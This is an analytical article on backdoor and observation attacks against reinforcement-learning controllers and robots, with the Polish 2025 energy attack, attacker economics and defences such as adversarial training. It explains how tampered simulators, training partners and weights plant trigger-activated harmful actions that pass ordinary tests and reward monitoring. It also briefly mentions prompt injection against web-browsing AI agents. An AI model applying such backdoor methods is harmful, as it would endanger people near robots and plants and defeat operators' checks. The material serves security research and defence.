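A backdoor is a planted response that stays inactive until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in what the policy observes. It is hard to find because ordinary tests do not set it off. The trigger may be an object in a camera's view, a pattern in the sensor readings or a series of movements by another agent.

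Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, write the attacker's two aims as separate conditions. Let s be a normal state, δ(s) the same state with the trigger added, and a⁺ the action that the attacker wants. The tampered policy is π⁺. If the controller chooses from a fixed list of actions, the attacker wants

π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) = 1 for every s, with |V⁺(s) − V(s)| as small as possible

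V⁺(s) is the tampered policy's expected return from state s when no trigger appears, and V(s) is the expected return of an untampered policy trained in the same way. The tampered policy must therefore respond reliably to the trigger and perform normally without it. For continuous actions, such as a wheel speed, the policy's action only needs to be close to a⁺.

Making the planted response reliable can conflict with preserving the policy's ordinary performance. Training steps that plant the response teach the policy little about its task, and heavy tampering can spoil what it learns from the other steps. In *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this conflict on a small wheeled robot. When they tampered with 5 per cent of the training steps, the planted response worked 83.5 per cent of the time, and the robot completed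 its ordinary navigation task 89.1 per cent of the time. When they tampered with 15 per cent, the response worked 89.4 per cent of the time, but task completion fell to 81.6 per cent, a drop that a careful buyer might notice.

Cui, Han and colleagues had addressed the same problem in *BadRL* in 2024. Earlier attacks required so much tampering that they were laborious and easier to detect, so the team concentrated its changes on the few training steps that mattered most.

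### How the required access has shrunk

The early attacks assumed that the attacker already had access to the victim's training process. *TrojDRL* (2019), which describes itself as the first demonstration of a training-time backdoor in deep RL, added a trigger to a small percentage of the observations and changed the corresponding rewards, so that the attacker's chosen action seemed to earn a high reward whenever the trigger was present. One version left the policy's recorded actions unchanged but still altered the observations and rewards that the environment returned. Liu and colleagues object that an attacker with this much access would hardly need a backdoor.

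*BACKDOORL* (2021) reduced the access an attacker needs once the policy is running. An opponent triggers the backdoor with a series of moves, so, as with the adversarial policies of Gleave and colleagues, the attacker does not need to tamper with the victim's sensors. Planting the backdoor still required complete control of training, because the attacker built the victim's policy by training it to imitate prepared examples.

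SleeperNets, an attack that Rathbun, Amato and Oprea published in 2024, alters the stored record of training. The attacker waits for a training episode to finish, then rewrites selected observations and rewards before the policy learns from them. Knowing how the episode turned out makes the tampering efficient. Rathbun and colleagues now consider this level of access unrealistic for many attackers, because it often requires malware that can read and write the training computer's memory.

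*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) looks instead at what users download. One of its attacks replaces the software component that stores a policy's experience during training. Every policy trained with that component acquires the backdoor, even if the user starts again from scratch. A second attack edits the numerical weights of a finished policy, needs no training data and takes minutes of computing rather than hours or days. The team tested both in six Atari games. The tampered component still changes observations and rewards once it is running, so this attacker has much the same power over training as before, but gains it when the victim installs the component.

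Two attacks from 2026 do without any ability to change the rewards. One needs only a training partner, the other only a simulator.

### A tampered training partner

A policy that will have to deal with other agents needs to train with some, and developers can download these training partners ready-made. Liu and colleagues assume that an attacker supplies one of them. The malicious agent can observe the game and make legal moves, as any honest partner can, but it cannot tamper with the victim's observations, rewards or policy.

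The partner usually plays to win, but occasionally it makes the trigger moves and checks how the learner replies. If the learner gives the reply the attacker wants, the partner switches to a second policy, which the attacker has trained to lose as quickly as possible, and the learner collects the reward for winning. After any other reply, the partner goes back to playing to win. The victim's own software calculates every reward correctly, but the planted reply leads to a higher return than the alternatives, so the training algorithm will tend to learn it. After training, any opponent who knows the trigger can use it.

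An attacker cannot impose just any behaviour in this way. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Mohammadi and colleagues that forcing a chosen policy on a learner, without direct access to its training, is NP-hard even in small, simple environments, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Planting a short reply is a much more modest goal than forcing a whole policy.

All the experiments used simulated games. The main ones used the two-player Atari games Pong, Boxing and Surround (in which players try to trap each other). Smaller tests used a four-player volleyball version of Pong and a pushing game with continuous movements. The researchers trained the victim agents with two RL algorithms and two types of neural network, one of which had a memory of earlier moments in the game.

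The paper's headline figures come from the favourable end of its results: 3 per cent of the training data corrupted, a peak success rate of more than 90 per cent, and a loss of more than 80 per cent of the victim's return. Across the twelve combinations of game, algorithm and network, the trigger worked between 31 and 91 per cent of the time, with the best result in Boxing on a network with memory. Networks with memory were more vulnerable in every comparison, probably because the reward for the planted reply arrives some time after it.

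The loss of return also depended on how often the opponent used the trigger. In the same Boxing test, the victim's average return fell from 82.6 to 13.1 (a drop of 84 per cent) when trigger moves took up 30 per cent of the game, but only to 67.9 (18 per cent) when they took up 10 per cent.

The 3 per cent figure is the probability that the partner starts the trigger at any given step of normal play. Each trigger lasts several steps, and a successful one leads to a period of losing, so the attack probably affected more than 3 per cent of training.

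Liu and colleagues describe the attack as hard to distinguish from normal training. Their results for Pong, using a network without memory, are less clear. The returns in this table come from games played without the trigger.

| Chance of starting the trigger during training | Trigger success | Ordinary return |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.9 |
| 1% | 33.4% | 18.8 |
| 2% | 34.7% | 18.8 |
| 3% | 34.4% | 15.3 |
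| 4% | 51.3% | 14.8 |
| 5% | 55.4% | 12.2 |

Tampering rates of up to 2 per cent did not harm the victim's performance in ordinary play, but the trigger failed about two times in three. Making it work half the time reduced the victim's normal return by more than a fifth. In the pushing game, the ordinary return worsened from −24.4 to −42.7 at 3 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, the average length of a training game in Surround rose by almost half, from 1,241 steps to 1,837.

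These numbers differ visibly from those of an untampered run, but a user who has only trained with the tampered partner has no such run to compare them with. A return of 15.3 in Pong does not look suspicious unless the user knows that 18.9 was possible. The backdoor also faded slowly in Surround, where 128,000 further training steps against normal opponents lowered the trigger's success rate only from 83 to 70 per cent.

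### A tampered simulator

Rathbun and colleagues assume that the attacker develops and releases a simulator. Widely used robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive an action and return the machine's next state, while the user's own program calculates the reward. The attacker therefore cannot see or change the rewards and does not know what task the user will choose. The attack has to exploit something true of almost every task, and the researchers chose the fact that acting at random works badly.

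On a small share of steps, the tampered simulator adds the trigger to the observation it returns. If the policy responds with a⁺, the simulation continues normally. If it responds with anything else, the simulator replaces the policy's commands with random ones for a while, which lowers the return. If continuing normally is worth a return of 100 and a spell of random actions reduces it to 85, then in a triggered state a⁺ earns 100 and every other action earns 85, whatever the task is. The simulated physics stay accurate, and the tampering breaks only the link between the action the policy chose and the one the simulator carries out.

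During training, the simulator never carried out a⁺ in response to the trigger, so the policy could not learn that accelerating at that moment causes a crash. The harm appears when the policy runs on a real machine, which does carry out a⁺.

Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement. Let M be the user's real task and M′ the tampered version in which the policy trains. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A policy counts as reasonable if, in every state,

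V(s) > the average of Q(s, a) over all actions a

This means it does better than one random choice would. The theorems assume that every unreasonable policy has a reasonable alternative with a higher expected return in all states, so random behaviour is never part of the best solution.

Any policy that is optimal in M′ takes the action a⁺ in every triggered state (Theorem 1), because a⁺ carries no penalty in M′ and any other action leads to a period of random actions. Such a policy is also optimal in M in all normal states (Theorem 2). This follows almost directly, because a policy that always responds with a⁺ never enters the random periods, and the rest of its training is the same as in the untampered task.

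At the optimum, the attacker's two aims no longer conflict. But training on a finite budget rarely reaches the optimum, and the theorems do not establish how close it will come. Rathbun and colleagues argue that RL algorithms will achieve both aims because they are designed to find optimal policies, which is a reasonable expectation but not part of the proof. In their own tests on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, however, the planted response worked between 25 and 98 per cent of the time, depending on how strongly they applied the attack, and the most aggressive version cut the robot's ordinary return by about a third.

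The theorems also require that triggered states never occur in normal operation. The assumption about random behaviour matters less in practice. Some tasks contain states in which every action is equally good, such as a choice between two paths of the same length, but the researchers point out that the attack should still work if the policy later reaches states in which acting randomly leads to worse results.

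The team tested the attack in simulation on the hopping robot, a running robot, a reaching arm and two robot tasks of its own, with the trigger present in 1 per cent of training steps and random actions in another 0.2 to 2.3 per cent. The planted response worked 92 to 99 per cent of the time. Average ordinary returns ranged from 11 per cent below to 11 per cent above those of untampered policies, and varied a good deal between training runs. On the same five tasks, an adapted version of TrojDRL worked 5 to 66 per cent of the time. SleeperNets ranged from total failure to 99.8 per cent, but in the task where it scored highest, the robot's ordinary performance dropped by a third. Both older attacks were designed for fixed lists of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues adapted them to continuous control themselves, so the comparison may understate how well the older attacks can work.

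Success here means that the policy's action came within a set distance of a⁺, so these percentages do not count crashes.

In four Atari games, the planted response worked at least 98 per cent of the time. Games remain a common test for this research. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, another 2026 paper, reports almost 100 per cent success in twelve games. That result is weak evidence of how well such attacks would work on machines with noisy sensors and safety limits.

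### Backdoors on physical robots

Rathbun and colleagues list the results for their own two tasks under the heading of real-world environments, but those percentages also come from simulation. Their hardware evidence is video and speed measurements from two runs per task. In one task, a Turtlebot2, a small wheeled research robot, had to wait for another robot to cross a junction. It waited and then crossed safely without the trigger, but drove forward and hit the other robot when the trigger was present. In the other task, a larger Fetch robot carried a ball on a plate to a table. With the trigger, it turned sharply left, ran into a wall and dropped the ball.

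These runs show that a backdoor planted in simulation can survive the move to a physical robot, where camera images are noisier, but not how often it does. The team also made the transfer easier by building simulated rooms nearly identical to the real ones, with flat walls to keep other objects out of view.

Huang and colleagues measured success rates on a TurtleBot3 robot that navigated around obstacles with a camera and a laser scanner. The planted response worked 83.5 per cent of the time with one training algorithm and 76.3 per cent with another, compared with 12 to 57 per cent for older attacks. With the tampered policy, the robot completed its normal task 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 91.1 per cent for an untampered policy. The paper does not report the number of trials, so it is hard to tell how precise these percentages are.

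The robot's standard control software, which limited speed, smoothed movements and prevented collisions, stayed on throughout. Huang and colleagues found that such software weakens backdoors by suppressing abrupt commands. The older attacks were also limited because they altered only the camera image, while the laser readings kept changing in ways the attacker could not control. Attacks that look almost perfect in a game can therefore be much less effective on a robot with ordinary safeguards.

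The attacker in these results needs more access than Huang and colleagues describe. They state that their attacker can manipulate only a small fraction of the training data, but their method also adds a separate training step that pushes the policy towards the attacker's chosen action. Someone who only supplied data could not add that step. The measured rates therefore apply to an attacker who runs the training, such as a contractor or a publisher of finished policies.

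It is unclear which team was first. Rathbun and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first RL backdoor to trigger harmful behaviour on real robots. Their paper appeared in February 2026, a month after the TurtleBot3 study, but publication dates do not settle who ran the experiment first. Anyone making a broader claim about robots in general would also have to consider TrojanRobot, which the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes as a physical-world backdoor in a robot's vision-language model. That model interprets images and text and was not trained by the RL methods discussed here.

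The study with the most industrial hardware did not use RL. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained policies for two commercial robot arms, a FANUC and an xArm, to imitate human demonstrations. (This is a different team from the one that studied perturbations of a four-wheeled robot.) They altered five of the 50 demonstrations. In sorting and packing tasks, the arms then carried out the planted behaviour in 80–100% of runs with the trigger and did the job correctly in 80–100% of runs without it.

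In these tests the arm dropped a part while lifting it. The movement broke no limit on speed, torque or force, so safety software that checks only those limits would have allowed it. The TurtleBot3's safeguards suppressed abrupt movements, but such software may not detect a planted action whose only fault is that it is wrong for the task.

### How exposed developers are

How seriously to take these attacks depends on how often developers use components made by others. Liu and colleagues cite more than 2.6 billion downloads of pre-trained models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and a 2023 audit that found exploitable vulnerabilities in over 40 per cent of externally sourced models. These figures cover AI models of every kind, so they do not show how many people download RL policies. An exploitable flaw in a model's software is also not the same as a planted backdoor.

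For simulators, the research itself provides some evidence. Rathbun and colleagues trained their robots in PyBullet with publicly available training code, Liu and colleagues used public collections of games, and the *MARL2GRID-TR* benchmark runs on RTE's simulation software. Writing an accurate physics simulator takes years, so most research teams have good reason to use someone else's.

The Yokkaichi controller and the New England voltage study, by contrast, relied on the operators' own data and models. A stranger who posted a tampered simulator online would not have reached either one, but a dishonest employee at a supplier, or someone who broke into the supplier's computers, might have. The training-partner attack is even less relevant to a distillation tower, which has no opponents. It fits automated driving or groups of robots better, because policies for those tasks have to train with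 other agents.

Vyas and colleagues cite cases from general software to show that their scenario is realistic. In one, attackers published a malicious package that some users' computers installed in place of a genuine part of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Another involved a backdoor, registered as CVE-2024-3094, that could let an intruder run commands on other people's computers. These incidents show that attackers do use the supply chain, but neither involved a tampered policy, simulator or training partner. Vyas and colleagues describe backdoors in RL components as unexplored, and researchers built all the examples of such backdoors in these papers themselves.

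An attacker also has to produce the trigger after the controller is installed. That is easy with a mobile robot in a public place, where anyone can put an object in front of the camera. A plant controller, however, reads temperatures, pressures and levels from inside the equipment. To trigger a backdoor there, an attacker would have to falsify the readings or create the actual conditions, and someone who can falsify readings can already attempt an observation attack. The backdoor would make the result more predictable, but it would require another intrusion months earlier.

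### What inspection would catch

Ordinary performance tests are a poor way to find a backdoor, because the attacker has designed it to pass them. Watching the reward during operation may not help either. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, attacked policies that learn under an explicit safety limit. Such a policy seeks the highest total reward while keeping the expected total cost of unsafe behaviour below a threshold κ. The backdoor was designed to push that cost above κ when the trigger appears, without reducing the reward. A simulated car, for instance, would still reach its destination but drive through a hazard on the way. An operator who monitored only the reward would miss the violation, which would show up in the safety cost as it happened.

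Reading the code is more promising against the two attacks that don't alter the rewards. A simulator that replaces a policy's actions with random ones must contain code to do so. Rathbun and colleagues recommend using open-source or in-house simulators, whose code users can examine, though they warn that this is "not infallible". The tampered training partner has to track its own score and switch between behaviours, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is slightly more than a plain neural network can do. A user who accepted only the network's weights and ran them with trusted software would block the attack in its present form. Liu and colleagues suggest that later versions might remove this limitation.

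Editing a controller's weights adds no suspicious code for a reviewer to find. Comparing the downloaded file with the publisher's original would reveal changes made by someone else, but not a backdoor planted by the publisher, because the two files would match.

Checking the training data is harder still. Robotics simulators normally add random disturbances so that policies learn to cope with them, and may run thousands of copies of a task at once, so a few odd episodes do not stand out. Rewards are much easier to verify, because each one is a single number that the user can usually recalculate from the recorded states. Recalculating them could expose the kind of tampering that TrojDRL and SleeperNets rely on. It would not detect a tampered partner or simulator, because in both cases the user's own program calculated the rewards correctly.

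## Have learned controllers been attacked outside the laboratory?

Researchers toppled ANYmal and crashed the Turtlebot2 while testing their own robots. The most detailed public investigations of recent industrial sabotage, which followed an attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025, mention no attack on an RL policy. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for real attacks on several kinds of machine learning and described none on a learned controller. None of these investigators searched specifically for attacks on RL policies, so they could have missed one.

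### What the incident records contain

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures that held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion", which means tricking a trained model with altered input, returned two reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) counts 254 attacks dated 2018 to 2024, based on an automated search of the same database for words such as "attack". The two counts are not comparable, because a report that mentions an attack may describe an attack that used AI rather than one that targeted it.

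ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE, now grades each technique by the evidence for it, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The simulated attacks on grid controllers and driving policies would count as feasible, and the attack that made a real ANYmal robot fall might count as demonstrated.

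How much the lack of reports means depends on how many one would expect. Suppose N learned controllers are in service and attackers target a fraction a of them each year. If operators recognise a fraction d of the attacks for what they are, and a fraction p of those become public, the expected number of public reports per year is

N × a × d × p

Industry uses few learned controllers so far, so the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence about how often attackers would target them if they were common. Some invented numbers illustrate this. If there were 100 controllers, 2 per cent of them were attacked each year, a quarter of the attacks were recognised and half of those were made public, one would expect 0.25 reports a year, and the chance of seeing none in three years would be about 47 per cent. With 10,000 controllers and the same fractions, one would expect 25 reports a year, and three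 years without any would be strong evidence that attacks are rarer than assumed.

The fraction d may be small, because a policy acting on a false reading looks much like one with a faulty sensor or poor training. The Polish case shows how easily plant staff can misread even a crude attack.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They demanded no ransom and tried only to destroy. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, compares the attacks to arson.

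The intruders entered the wind and solar farms through internet-facing remote-access equipment that required only a password. Many devices inside still had their factory passwords. With administrator rights, the intruders disabled the units that connect each site to the distribution operator, so the operator could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely. The turbines and solar panels kept generating because the damaged units handled only communication and remote control.

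CERT Polska judged that the intruders had enough access to also put power generation at risk, but analyses indicated that the Polish grid would have stayed stable at that time even if all 30 sites had stopped. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly 5 per cent of the country's output.

At the large heat and power plant, the intruders obtained privileged accounts and used them to distribute a wiper, a program that destroys files. Security software detected the wiper altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines. A slightly modified version failed later the same day. Suspicious activity in the plant's network had begun in March, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were responsible.

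A second heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reports that the intruders reached it from a wind farm through a private mobile network that the distribution operator used to communicate with its sites. The network let any connected device contact any other. After exploring the plant's systems for a week, the intruders stopped several industrial controllers and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down.

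The plant's operators began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups while the intruders were still connected. The outage was short, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

Maintenance was under way that morning, and the plant at first assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, so it reported the event only for information. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it already knew about the other attacks. The analysis took more than three months because the reset had erased the controllers' logs and the intruders had wrecked the device they entered through. If a plant can mistake an attack that stops a turbine for a contractor's error, it could also overlook one that tricks a learned policy into choosing a bad valve setting.

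The equipment in both reports is conventional, and neither report mentions a learned controller. CERT Polska does believe, though, that the attackers used a language model to write part of the wiper used at the manufacturing company. That part used a shortcut that looked as if it would destroy files faster but was slower in practice.

### Who was responsible

CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attack largely overlapped with those of a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and other companies call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. The group was known for its interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before.

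ESET, whose security software blocked the wiper at the large plant, attributes the wiper to a different group, Sandworm, with medium confidence. It cites similarities to a wiper that Sandworm used in Ukraine, the way the attackers distributed the program, and Sandworm's history of attacking energy companies. *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, by the industrial security company Dragos, names ELECTRUM with moderate confidence, using Dragos's label for a group that overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska considered the similarities to Sandworm's tools too general to settle the attribution.

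In July 2026 the UK and EU member states jointly blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. The EU's statement, EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, also holds Centre 16 responsible for sabotage of Polish heat and power plants. This fits CERT Polska's finding, since Western agencies link Static Tundra to Centre 16, whereas researchers commonly link Sandworm to a unit of Russian military intelligence.

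The two attributions could both be correct. ESET attributes only the wiper to Sandworm, could not see how the intruders first got in, and suggests that another group may have done the preparatory work.

The UK government also said that the attack could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. CERT Polska's reports don't support that number. They describe a plant that supplies heat, not electricity, to almost 500,000 customers.

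### Stuxnet, the Ukrainian blackouts and Triton

Earlier attacks on industrial equipment also worked without exploiting machine learning. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by changing their speed while it replayed recordings of normal readings to the plant's monitoring system. This resembles an observation attack, except that the false readings hid the sabotage rather than caused it.

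In December 2015, intruders took over operators' computers at Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and used them to open circuit breakers. ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026) reports that the attack affected more than 230,000 people. A year later, software called Industroyer sent switching commands directly to equipment at a transmission substation, and part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour. ESET attributes both attacks to Sandworm.

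Triton, found in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted the safety controllers that shut equipment down when conditions become dangerous. The intruders accidentally set off a shutdown, which led to their discovery. Plants such as Yokkaichi rely on separate interlocks to contain a learned controller's mistakes, and Triton shows that determined attackers may target those interlocks too.

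### When fooling a policy would be worth the trouble

The Polish intruders could stop the turbine directly, so they would have gained nothing by tricking a neural network into stopping it. At Yokkaichi, fixed rules limit what the policy can command, so tricking it would gain an intruder less than taking over the control system, and would take more work to prepare. Someone with the access that ANYmal's attackers had could probably command the robot to fall.

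Attacking learned controllers takes less effort per machine if one piece of work can affect many machines. A company may run the same policy on a whole fleet of robots, so a flaw found in one would exist in all of them. A tampered simulator could reach every developer who trained a policy in it. In either case the attacker does the research once, while breaking into each site separately would take roughly the same effort every time, unless the sites share passwords, as CERT Polska believes Polish energy sites often do.

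Deceiving a policy may also leave fewer traces. The harmful commands come from the authorised controller, so in a command log the attack would look like a poor choice by an ordinary controller. The falsified readings might still reveal the attack. In the house-battery experiment by Broda-Milian and colleagues, the most damaging attack was also the most obvious. This suggests that an attacker who wants to stay hidden would do better to cause slow financial losses or extra wear than sudden destruction. The Polish turbine case shows that cruder methods can also go unrecognised, at least for a while.

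Attacking a policy makes the most sense when the attacker has no access to the computers. Robots and vehicles share streets and buildings with strangers, who could try to move in ways that the policy handles badly, as simulated humanoids did in Gleave and colleagues' experiments.

Fixed installations that rely on outside information can have a similar weakness. The house controller, for instance, read weather data and electricity prices. An attacker who falsified these at the supplier would not have to enter the building's network. But the attackers in the experiment could alter every reading, so the results don't show how much harm false prices and weather data would do alone.

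### The evidence that attackers choose simpler routes

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers will not pay for a sophisticated method when a cheap one works, and that defenders spend their budgets on the attacks they see. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why the company should prioritise adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) when so many attacks of more common kinds already got through.

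Their main evidence comes from a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which are fake web pages designed to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers checked about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples, then examined how each had confused the detector. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as altering the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping images (20), and some pages combined several. None of this required calculations on the detector's neural network, though the researchers acknowledge that they could not prove how any page was made.

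The sample was also limited to pages that left the detector uncertain. If a sophisticated attack had fooled the detector completely, it would have classified the page as harmless with high confidence, and the researchers would never have seen it. The study is good evidence that simple methods are common, but it could have missed advanced ones.

A second case is Facebook's spam defence, which puts several layers before its content model. It checks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and examines the content of a post last. Blocked spammers usually cannot tell which layer stopped them. Academic attacks typically target only the content model. Learned controllers in industry have comparable layers around them, so defeating the policy alone may achieve little.

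Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winning team of two sent 320 queries to the detectors and took 42 days, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, sent 608 and took 12 days. Research papers often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, which would make the winners' attack look easier even though it took longer. Studies of RL attacks can similarly understate the effort when they count falsified steps but leave out the time spent building a simulator and training the attacker.

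The research literature contains little information on such costs. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 27 per cent did not mention economics, and only 20 per cent included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

All this evidence concerns spam, phishing and similar problems, where criminals want a profit and can try again cheaply. A state that wants to sabotage a plant has a larger budget and fewer chances, and Stuxnet shows that some states will pay for elaborate work. Still, the attackers in the Polish case, whom two sets of investigators link to Russian state groups, relied largely on weak passwords.

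### Whether attackers will follow the technology

One reply is that attackers had little reason to study learned controllers while hardly anyone used them. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out powerful attackers turning to machine-learning models in future. Newer work has not settled the disagreement. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies their argument to systems that detect network intrusions, but relies on their evidence rather than new incidents.

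*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises a different objection, that attackers could fool a model by trying random changes to its input and keeping the ones that work. They would not need to calculate gradients, the slopes that show which change to an input would affect the model most. Lee and colleagues' attackers used similar trial and error to learn to divert simulated robots. So even if real attackers avoid the methods in most research papers, models are not necessarily safe.

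One fraud shows that criminals will attack a model that blocks their access to money. MITRE records losses of more than $77 million from an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system. The fraudsters animated photographs of faces and fed them to the system in place of live camera video. They manipulated the model's input without needing to know its parameters, which supports the view that attackers prefer simple methods.

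However, wide deployment does not immediately bring advanced attacks. Google searched the public web for hidden instructions meant to hijack AI assistants that read web pages. Anyone who can publish a page can attempt this, so it is far easier than reaching a plant's sensors. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that most examples seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners, who had not adopted the advanced techniques from research.

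The history of attacks on power grids best supports the idea that attackers follow deployment. Dragos notes that ELECTRUM's targets in Ukraine were distribution control centres in 2015 and a transmission substation in 2016. By 2025, Poland had many small wind and solar sites with remote connections and tight security budgets, and attackers targeted the weakest parts of those sites, the remote access and communications equipment. If learned controllers spread through industry, the first attacks on them may well come through the computers that store and update the policies, long before anyone searches for a damaging sequence of sensor errors.

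## What protects a learned controller, and what does it cost?

The intruders in Poland relied largely on weak passwords and open networks, so a learned controller needs the same basic security as any other industrial computer. Strong access control keeps most attackers away from the sensors, the policy and the training files. Other defences matter when an attacker gets past it or doesn't need access, as when stepping in front of a robot is enough. These defences change the policy, check its inputs and outputs, or check the components used to build it.

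### Training the policy against attacks

Adversarial training means training a policy against attacks so that it learns to withstand them. It places the attacker's search for the most harmful false observations ô inside a second search, in which the designer looks for the policy π with the best worst case:

maximise over π { minimise over ô E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] } subject to ‖ôₜ − oₜ‖ ≤ ε at every step

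Finding the most damaging false observations exactly would take far too long when the policy is a neural network. Training programs therefore use an approximate attack to produce false observations, adjust the policy to cope with them, and repeat. This doesn't guarantee robustness, because the policy has been trained only against the attacks the program found.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, March 2026) tested the method on a simulated local network of 123 buses with 20 solar installations. The controller adjusted transformers, capacitors, batteries and the solar installations' electronics once an hour. The attacker knew the policy's parameters and could shift every voltage reading by up to 10 per cent of the nominal value, twice the 5 per cent deviation allowed for the true voltages.

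The researchers used a simple attack, which calculated the false readings in one step, and a stronger one, which refined them over several. They trained one controller without attacks and one against each attack, then ran every controller for 50 simulated days. Rewards are negative because they are sums of penalties, so values closer to zero are better.

| Training | Reward, no attack | Reward, simple attack | Violations, simple attack | Reward, stronger attack | Violations, stronger attack |
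|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | −7.11 | −23.34 | 3,000 | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| Simple attack | −6.88 | −9.43 | 0 | −10.35 | 257 |
| Stronger attack | −6.73 | −9.16 | 0 | −8.49 | 0 |

Training against the stronger attack eliminated the voltage violations, while training against the simple one left 257, so the protection depended on the strength of the attack used in training.

The defence also does not seem to have worsened performance in ordinary operation, where the controller trained against the stronger attack did slightly better than the one trained without attacks. But the latter was a weak baseline, since it learned more slowly than the others and let voltages leave their permitted range 650 times when nobody was attacking it. A well-trained ordinary controller might have outperformed the defended one.

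Chung and Zhang acknowledge that their method needs more computing and may slow training. For machine learning in general, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the extra computing at 100 to more than 1,000 times the normal amount, and add that robust models are usually less accurate. The best-protected voltage controller also changed equipment settings more often under the simple attack, which increases wear. It made 8.7 changes an hour, compared with 7.6 for the controller trained against that attack.

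The largest gap is the narrow range of attackers tested. Chung and Zhang tested the controllers with the same attacks and settings used in training, and each attack calculated its false readings one step at a time. The voltage controller has not been tested against an attacker trained to plan ahead. In tests by Tjhay and colleagues, that kind of attacker did far more damage than errors calculated step by step.

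### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

Stopping a known attack may leave another weakness open. Shi and colleagues showed this in simulation with the simpler of their two walking policies. They first trained an attacker that could push the robot along its path and towards one side but not the other, and it made the robot fall. They retrained the policy against this attacker, then trained a new attacker against the retrained policy and let it push towards both sides. The robot fell again, mainly because of pushes in the direction the first attacker could not use.

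The researchers created this gap deliberately, and the second attacker had more freedom than the first, so the result does not mean that retraining is useless. But repeating the original attack would have missed the remaining weakness.

Retraining worked much better on the policy that had let the robot fall when its orientation estimate was wrong by up to 3 degrees. During retraining, each simulated robot had a 5 per cent chance of meeting the trained attacker instead of random disturbances. Shi and colleagues kept this share low because too many attacks can make a policy over-cautious. They then trained new attackers against the retrained policy. None could topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the real robot also stayed upright while an operator disturbed it further.

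The retrained policy walked about as well as before. On four types of terrain, its average error in following the requested speed changed by less than 0.01 metres per second, and its average joint torque changed by less than 2 newton-metres.

This is the strongest evidence for adversarial training on a physical machine, because the attackers had a new chance to adapt to the defence. Their failure does not prove that the controller is safe. Shi and colleagues found that each attack training run tended to settle on one strategy, so a tester needs several runs with different aims, such as overloading a motor or making the body hit a leg.

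Training with random disturbances takes less effort than training against an attacker, but it protects less. The team trained a third policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons. It withstood stronger attacks than a policy trained without pushes, but a trained attacker limited to the same 100 newtons could still make it fall. Retraining the policy against that attacker raised the force needed to topple it.

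### Limiting how sharply the policy responds

A designer can also make the policy less sensitive by keeping its Lipschitz constant L, the steepest response anywhere, small. For common types of neural network,

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖

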